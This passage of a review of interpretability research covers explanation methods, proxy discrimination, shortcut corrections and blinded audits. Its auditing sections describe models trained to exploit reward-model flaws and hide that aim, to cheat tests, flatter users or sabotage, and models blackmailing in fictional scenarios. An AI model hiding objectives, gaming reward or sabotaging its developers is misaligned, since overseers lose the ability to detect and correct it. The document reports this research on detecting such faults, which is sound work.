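Only participants who received a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which is true if "effective" means leading people to reject the model. But unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt among unwarned participants, but not enough to make them reject the model.

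The husky experiment may have turned out better partly because the students had to say how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, which directed their attention to the shortcut. Adebayo's participants instead had to decide whether to recommend a model.

### Discrimination without the protected feature

An employer may want to use explanations to show that a hiring model doesn't discriminate by sex or race. A low importance score for sex is weak evidence of this, because even a Shapley value of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature. And if the model does ignore the column labelled "sex", other features can stand in for it.

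Suppose that 80% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants have a career gap, and that the model rejects everyone with a gap. It then accepts 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The score for sex is correctly zero, because changing "female" to "male" on an application never changes the output.

The stand-in may also be spread over many features. If a model adds up features xᵢ with weights wᵢ, the difference between the average scores of men and women is

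Σ wᵢ × (average of xᵢ among men − average of xᵢ among women)

A model's weight for sex can be zero while its other features together produce a large difference between men's and women's scores. If ten features, such as sports, job titles and choice of university, each lower women's average score by 0.3 points, women score 3 points lower on average, though no single feature stands out in an explanation.

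An employer that knows its applicants' sex can detect the difference without explaining the model, by comparing the results for men and women. The terms in the sum can then help show which features are responsible. Attribution scores cannot show whether a career gap is a fair reason to reject someone, because that depends on the job and the law.

A developer cannot remove a patient's sex from an image by deleting a column, as they could with a table. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, including X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. If a disease is more common among men at both the training hospital and a second hospital, a classifier can gain accuracy by using sex, and a test at the second hospital will not expose it. A heat map would be little help because it shows which parts of the image the model used, but not whether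 the model used them to infer sex.

### Blinded audits of language models

Researchers have used language models to test more directly whether investigators can find unknown faults. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other teams try to discover what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

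Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning depended heavily on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and on a tool for searching the model's training data, which most outsiders would not have.

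AuditBench compares the tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, with 14 planted behaviours among them, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With an ordinary chat window, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

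The value of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models that had learned from example conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference.
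- On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that only generate prompts did better, with 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. There, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but despite this useful clue the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. The people who looked at Adebayo's heat maps also had this difficulty.

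Some of this may be because the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a more capable agent and still found no benefit when they studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They had an AI system read a language model's answers to many prompts, pick out strange ones, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short program's outputs in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

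Another agent then had to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders and two other interpretability tools did not help it predict better than it could from reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the behaviour and the concept that the edit targeted, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent run the edits, since it could then have observed the answer. Their own system had found the odd behaviours that way, by running the model and changing its prompts, for one or two dollars per investigation.

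Examining a model's internals may be more useful when its stated reasons are missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. When a model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved predictions of the model's decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders brought no reliable benefit.

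Planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show particular behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters, and used several training methods for each behaviour. The models showed each behaviour about equally often whichever method was used, but how easily interpretability tools detected it depended strongly on the method. When the researchers mixed the behaviour into a model's normal training, as might happen by accident, it was often harder to detect than when they added it afterwards. Success in an auditing game may therefore not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

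### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A single experiment can confirm a fault. Once a copyright tag had turned a Ferrari into a "horse", it no longer mattered how reliable heat maps are in general. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often it would have found a fault that was there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a serious hidden fault, and let d be the share of such faults that the search detects. If there are no false alarms, the probability of a fault after a clean search is

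p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability p that a model has a hidden bias is 50%, and the probability d that a search would find that bias is 58%, about the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, then a search that finds nothing lowers p to 30%. If d is 22%, the average rate for the hardest models there, the same result lowers p only to 44%.

Auditors rarely know d for the faults that worry them most. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. An audit that misses 63% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide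 what they were doing, so we can infer little from the result about models that do hide it.

Newer methods have the same gap. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a hidden behaviour by training a small part of the model on similar examples. The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to begin with, and its developers have not established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

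For a fault that a method cannot show at all, d is zero and the formula simply returns p.

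## Does correcting a bias found this way improve behaviour on new data?

Once the hospital staff know that their classifier relies on metal tags, they can try to correct it in several ways:

- They can delete the feature by covering the corner of every image before the classifier receives it.
- They can change the training data, for example by pasting tags onto images of healthy patients until the tag no longer predicts the disease.
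- They can change the training procedure so that it penalises reliance on the corner of the image.
- They can find the activity inside the network that represents the tag and cancel it.

Held-out data from the first hospital is a poor test of these corrections, because a classifier that stops using the tag may well score lower there even if it does much better at a hospital without tags. Researchers therefore test corrections on data where the shortcut is missing or misleading.

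### Deleting words

LIME's developers tested whether people who knew nothing about machine learning could correct a classifier. They started with the newsgroup classifier that had scored only 57.3% on new web pages about religion. Ten Mechanical Turk workers each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The developers deleted each worker's words and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five more workers did the same for each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

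Average accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers deleted words, even though the workers did not know the pages existed. It rose more when the posts were selected for variety than when they were selected at random. With varied posts, three rounds removed about 200 words and took just under 11 minutes per classifier. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete, with 174 of the 200 each chosen by at least half of them.

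This is good evidence that a correction based on explanations can carry over to a different source of data. It doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because no comparison group deleted words from a plain list. The task was also unusually easy, because deleting a word doesn't damage the rest of the text. In other data, the remaining features may reveal what a deleted one did. For example, a career gap can hint at an applicant's sex.

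### Penalties for wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, keep the suspect features in the data and penalise the model for using them. A person marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and training then minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the examples, k over the possible answers and j over the parts of the input, such as pixels. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. The last term discourages large parameters θᵢ. In the middle term, which is new, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked part j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the derivative is the slope of the model's output with respect to that part. This term is therefore large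 if small changes to the marked parts alter the output.

Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy. Ross and colleagues advise against this because the held-out data contain the same shortcut, so the method would tend to select a weak penalty. They recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equally large.

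They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant did as well on the test images as one trained on digits without squares, which scored 96%. In a second experiment, each example combined measurements of a tumour with measurements of an iris flower. Removing the flower measurements from the test data reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly changed the accuracy of a network trained with the penalty.

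People may not need to mark every example. On a set of small artificial images, making the network switch from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It trains a model, then trains another with a penalty on the features the first used most, and repeats this until an expert has several accurate models to choose from. On the digits, the second model already avoided the shortcut, but later models used the squares again, so the expert still has to recognise the right one.

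Because the penalty is based on slopes, it can miss a network's reliance on the corner. Suppose a network's output jumps from "healthy" to "diseased" as the corner's brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and is flat elsewhere. If every corner in the training data has a brightness of 0 or 1, the slope and the penalty are zero for every image, even though the output depends entirely on the corner. So a low penalty, or a heat map that no longer highlights the corner, is not enough to show that the correction worked. The test with random grey squares is more convincing because it changed the shortcut itself.

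### Correcting a model interactively

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, made this process interactive. The model presents an example with its output and an explanation, and a person can correct either. If the output is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the system can apply a penalty like the one above, calculated at the network's last image-processing layer instead of at the pixels. Alternatively, it can add counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of the image with the irrelevant part randomised and the label unchanged. Counterexamples work with any kind of model.

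The researchers first simulated a person who always gave correct feedback. On pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, a network trained without corrections scored 48% on a test where the squares were random. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty.

They also corrected a classifier that used the copyright tag on horse pictures. Its heat maps stopped highlighting the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. This test doesn't show whether the classifier became better at recognising horses without tags.

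Their main case used images of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Heat maps showed that it recognised the infected samples by the gel under the leaf. A plant biologist marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with the penalty.

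| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the whole image's average colour | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy by four points on the original images and raised it by up to 32 points on the altered ones, where the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The altered backgrounds are a reasonable substitute for new data, but the leaves still came from the same laboratory. For a network trained on ordinary colour images, no setting of the penalty fully removed the reliance on the background. Those images contained less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the gel.

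### Removing features inside a network

Gender cues are spread throughout a biography, so they are harder to mark than the corner of an image. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed them inside the network instead. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender alone was enough to predict the profession.

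The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero, with or without retraining the classifier on the same data afterwards. The table shows the results on a balanced test set that included male nurses and female professors.

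| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The correction did almost as well as training on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The original labels fit both rules, and the explanation let people specify which one was intended. When the researchers tried the same method on single units, almost none were interpretable enough to judge. The result depends on a sparse autoencoder separating gender from profession, and the researchers already knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features.

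Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a similar idea to larger language models that screened job applicants. They gave the models real résumés and changed only the names or other cues to race and gender. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate worked, and the models recommended interviews at nearly equal rates. This correction failed in more realistic tests. When the researchers added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the instructions, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

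To correct the models internally, Karvonen and Marks took the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and White applicants. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u. If b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the correction replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves every activation to the midpoint, so that its position along u no longer carries information about the group. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer.

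The remaining differences were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5 points. The correction carried over to real résumés and several employers, although the researchers had computed the directions from short artificial scenarios. It also worked when a résumé had no revealing name but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

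Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt that removed only about half of the racial bias and generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Their own study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its scenarios lacked a detailed job description. It measured whether similar applicants got similar answers, which doesn't establish that the models chose the right people to interview.

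### When there are several shortcuts

Most of these experiments had one known shortcut, but real data often have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts: the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each shortcut matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Many correction methods reduced the errors caused by one shortcut but increased those caused by the other.

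Multiple shortcuts also occur in ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. This shortcut is in addition to the known problems with backgrounds and textures.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how a correction can make some results worse. Suppose the hospital's classifier adds up evidence from the lungs (weight 2), a metal tag (weight 1.5) and a dark border left by one scanner (weight 3). Evidence for the right answer is positive and evidence for the wrong one is negative, so the classifier is right if the total is above zero. The lungs always point to the right answer.

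| Misleading evidence | Original classifier | Tag ignored | Tag and border ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Tag | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Border | 0.5 | −1 (wrong) | 2 |
| Tag and border | −2.5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 2 |

For patients with a misleading border, the tag had happened to compensate, so the classifier misclassifies them once it ignores the tag. The border's weight is still 3. Errors from one shortcut can therefore increase after another is corrected, even if the model relies on the remaining shortcut no more than before. In Alavi's simplified linear model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy for the worst group, but it can lower accuracy for other groups.

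Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Making the classifier ignore the watermark raised accuracy for the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Correcting both shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%.

Correcting some shortcuts did not protect against others. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, Alavi corrected four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that most tests check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts. Such tests can miss a model that has switched to an unknown one.

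The corrections can also introduce errors. Alavi made the bird classifier ignore the background by training it on pictures with swapped backgrounds. When 5% of these pictures also had the wrong bird pasted in but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. This is a risk if an image generator makes the counterexamples and nobody checks them.

### Training on cases like the test

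Developers of language models face a similar problem when they correct unwanted behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Such training can therefore make a test less useful for detecting a problem without reducing the problem much.

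A different dataset, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked better. The AI has no opportunity to misbehave itself in these conversations. This dataset produced the same improvement on the original scenarios with 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour.

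Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend).

Some corrections have carried over more widely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on the tests the agents had optimised for, on another test they had not used, and in audits with longer conversations. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers could already measure these faults well, which is not true of a bias just noticed in a heat map.

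### Evidence that a correction has carried over

The most direct evidence comes from changing the shortcut and running the corrected model again. The hospital can add tags to some X-rays, remove them from others and count how often the output changes. Alavi shows how to turn such a count into a guarantee. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error,

error rate on altered data ≤ error rate on ordinary data + c / (1 − δ)

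where c is the share of alterations that change the output, and δ is an upper limit on the share that accidentally damaged the relevant content, such as the lungs. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary X-rays, c is 2% and δ is 10%, the error rate on the altered X-rays is at most about 7.2%. The guarantee assumes that the process for rejecting bad alterations doesn't favour some kinds of image over others. It covers only the alterations that the staff tried, one at a time, and says nothing about the dark border if they altered only tags.

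Testing combinations of known shortcuts shows whether one correction has exposed another problem. To check for shortcuts that nobody has identified, the staff need data from correctly diagnosed patients at hospitals that played no part in finding or correcting the bias. They should reserve some of these data for a final test and not use them to choose between corrections.

A comparison with other ways of retraining can show whether knowing the shortcut helped. On the bird photographs, retraining with random alterations from the same collection raised accuracy for the worst group from 66.5% to 76.3%, while retraining with alterations aimed at the classifier's shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

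A model can still perform poorly after its biases have been completely corrected. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added shortcuts. The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% when all the shortcuts were misleading. After Alavi corrected all four, it scored about 71% in the group where it did worst, because it had trouble recognising the animals themselves.

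## Can knowledge of a model's internals predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Tests on altered X-rays cover only the alterations that the hospital staff think of making. If the staff understood the computation inside their classifier, they might be able to predict how it would treat images that nobody has collected yet. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this kind of understanding by reverse-engineering networks. They look for the circuit behind a behaviour and try to explain what each part computes. They test the explanation by intervening on the network, for example by removing a part's contribution (ablation) or copying its activity from one input to another, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

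Such checks usually use the same kind of data as the original investigation, so an explanation can pass them and still fail on other data. Several groups have tested this, mostly on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words or single symbols, and its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. For each position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with lists called keys, one for every position up to that point. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information the position receives from each of the others. Researchers can read these weights directly, so many explanations of transformers start with them.

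### Simplified copies of a bracket matcher

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to continue strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "([]{" the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The researchers scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

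They tested three kinds of new string. In the examples below, the training data are imagined to contain only "([])" and "()[]".

| Test strings | Example | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure, different bracket types | {()} | perfect |
| New structure, familiar depth | ([]{}) | nearly perfect |
| Deeper nesting | ([{}]) | about 75% |

The models seemed to work in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to give most of its attention to the bracket that needed closing. To study the second layer, Friedman and colleagues simplified it, as many researchers do. They collected its queries and keys for 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which these varied most. This gave them a simplified copy of the model to run on the same tests.

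When reduced to four dimensions, the copy matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the strings with familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the copy often gave a different answer, so anyone who relied on the copy would have underestimated the original. The four dimensions seem to have captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for the familiar strings. A copy with eight dimensions shared the original's typical mistakes at shallow depths, but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

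Another simplification had the opposite flaw. Its second layer gave all its attention to whichever bracket had the largest weight in the original. It matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some deep strings, the original gave the matching bracket the largest weight but spread so much attention over the others that its output was wrong. The explanation "the model attends to the matching bracket" would therefore have been good on most tests, but would have predicted success in some cases where the model failed.

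The researchers found a similar gap in larger models trained to continue Java code. Simplified copies agreed with these models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise copying, such as repeating a variable name. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

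Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it can still drop a feature that matters a great deal for new inputs, because the feature varies too little. They also simplified only one part of a model at a time, and a full explanation would require simplifying many.

### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to give a yes-or-no answer for strings of round brackets. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

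- The counting rule gives "yes" if the whole string, of length n, has equal numbers of both, so that o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened, so that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The string "())(()" separates them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
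| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule gives "yes" because there are three brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule gives "no" because more brackets have closed than opened at position 3.

In another case of underspecification, all 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the familiar kind but differed on 1,000 strings like the one above. Sixty-six models output "yes" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 output "no" at least 90% of the time.

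Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads whose weights, at the end of the string, separated the positions with a negative difference from the rest. They reasoned that a model that tracks these violations probably follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to answer mostly by the nesting rule. About a third of the nesting models had no such head, so the method missed them.

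They also tested predictions for models they had set aside. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model scores higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the prediction | Similar models set aside | A whole training setting set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
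| Training settings, such as number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The developer's training settings were the best predictor of a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs when other models with the same settings were available for comparison. Without such models, the settings were almost useless, but attention patterns still helped.

### Signs and causes

The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help to carry it out. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all the positions available to it, which removed the patterns. On familiar strings, this lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, the effect depended on the type of head a model had:

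- Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to the violations. Without the patterns, models with these heads followed the nesting rule less.
- Sign-matching heads give more weight to the violations only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise to all the other positions. Without the patterns, models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more*.

The string in the table suggests why. Its final difference is 0, as it is for every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head gives little weight to position 3, the only position that shows the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues suspect that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Either way, the heads indicate that a model has learned the rule, although they don't cause it to do so.

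The ablation's effects on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effects on new ones. Removing a part may make no difference on familiar data because other parts compensate for it, and they may not do so on other data. An ablation test on the first hospital's X-rays could therefore poorly predict what the same part does at the second.

Many researchers consider an explanation faithful only if interventions confirm it. Li and colleagues propose judging it instead by whether it predicts the model's outputs for unseen inputs. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without showing that one causes the other. The choice of standard should depend on the purpose. A reliable correlate may be enough to decide whether to use a model in a new setting, but repairing the model requires knowing the cause. For example, removing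 the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

To use a pattern as a sign of a rule, however, researchers must first train many models and observe what they do on the new inputs. They then have to assume that the next model resembles the ones they studied. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings shows that this assumption can quickly become less reliable.

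The sign was also weaker in a second task. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turned statements into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"), but a model could instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). Fifty-nine models had an attention head that gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these, 76% mostly used the correct rule on new sentences, which is only modestly higher than the figure of about 67% for all 79 models that the reported results imply. Ablating these heads had almost no effect.

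### Predicting which answers are wrong

The researchers in the bracket experiments predicted a model's rule. A hospital would also like to know which of its classifier's outputs are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to identify wrong outputs from a language model, Llama 3 8B, by checking whether it was using its normal mechanism (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025).

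One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model compares the price with each limit and then combines the results. To find where the network represents one of these comparisons, the researchers run it on two prompts and swap part of its activity:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r₁ + QᵀQ r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the activity in one layer for the two prompts, and Q picks out a few directions. A search adjusts Q until each swap has the effect on the output that changing only the result of that comparison should have.

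Suppose a new prompt gives prices in lira instead of dollars. The researchers copy the activity that represents one comparison from this prompt into several dollar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the mechanism is working normally on the lira prompt, each dollar prompt should produce the output that matches the copied result. The more dollar prompts do so, the more likely the model's answer to the lira prompt is right, and the researchers can run this test without knowing the right answer.

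Huang and colleagues compared this check with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The scores below measure how well each method tells right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Test | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe | Mechanism check |
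|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the familiar format | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Identifying the recipient in a sentence, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Following an instruction, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best method for familiar prices, but it lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. The mechanism check lost much less, and it was the best method in eight of ten such changes. This is the strongest evidence so far that knowing how a model works can help predict its behaviour under a distribution shift.

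The method needs a good account of the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam, Huang and colleagues knew little more than that the questions were multiple-choice, and the check predicted slightly less well than the model's confidence. The method also depends on the task staying the same. Changing a currency symbol doesn't alter which numbers lie between two others, but another illness that clouds the lungs can make a classifier wrong even when its mechanism works normally.

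The check can also predict failure better than success. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models sums written in digits ("44 + 22") and in words. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums in digits, but only 36.4% of those in English words and 6.8% of those in Italian. For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of units that contributed most to sums in digits, then measured how much these units contributed to each sum in words. The answer was almost always wrong when they contributed little, and more likely to be right, though far from certain to be, when they contributed a lot.

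The model's uncertainty about its next token takes much less computation to measure, and it predicted correctness at least as well as the contribution of these units. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English, and the units' contribution explained 11.0%. For Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. The two measures were partly independent, so using both worked better than using either alone.

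Circuits may also help developers choose between models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class of image, such as dogs or horses, in several styles of picture. They then calculated

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

where each comparison is between two styles. A model scores well if it recognises dogs in much the same way in each style, and differently from horses. On a standard set of images, the score ranked 48 models by their accuracy on unfamiliar styles with a correlation of 0.88, against 0.58 for a common method that compares activations instead of circuits.

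Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, if a more accurate model always has a higher average score, the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

### Sparse autoencoders under the same test

Huang and colleagues looked for specific variables they already had reason to expect. Sparse autoencoders would be more convenient, since they produce a dictionary of features without being told what to look for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features remain reliable on unfamiliar data.

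The researchers tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. One kind of detector used the model's raw activations, and the other used a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the second kind to generalise better, because a detector with only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

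Instead, the detector that used raw activations was nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks, scoring 0.999 on the scale used above. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. One that used about 20 features could, and it also did well on held-out data of the familiar kind, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

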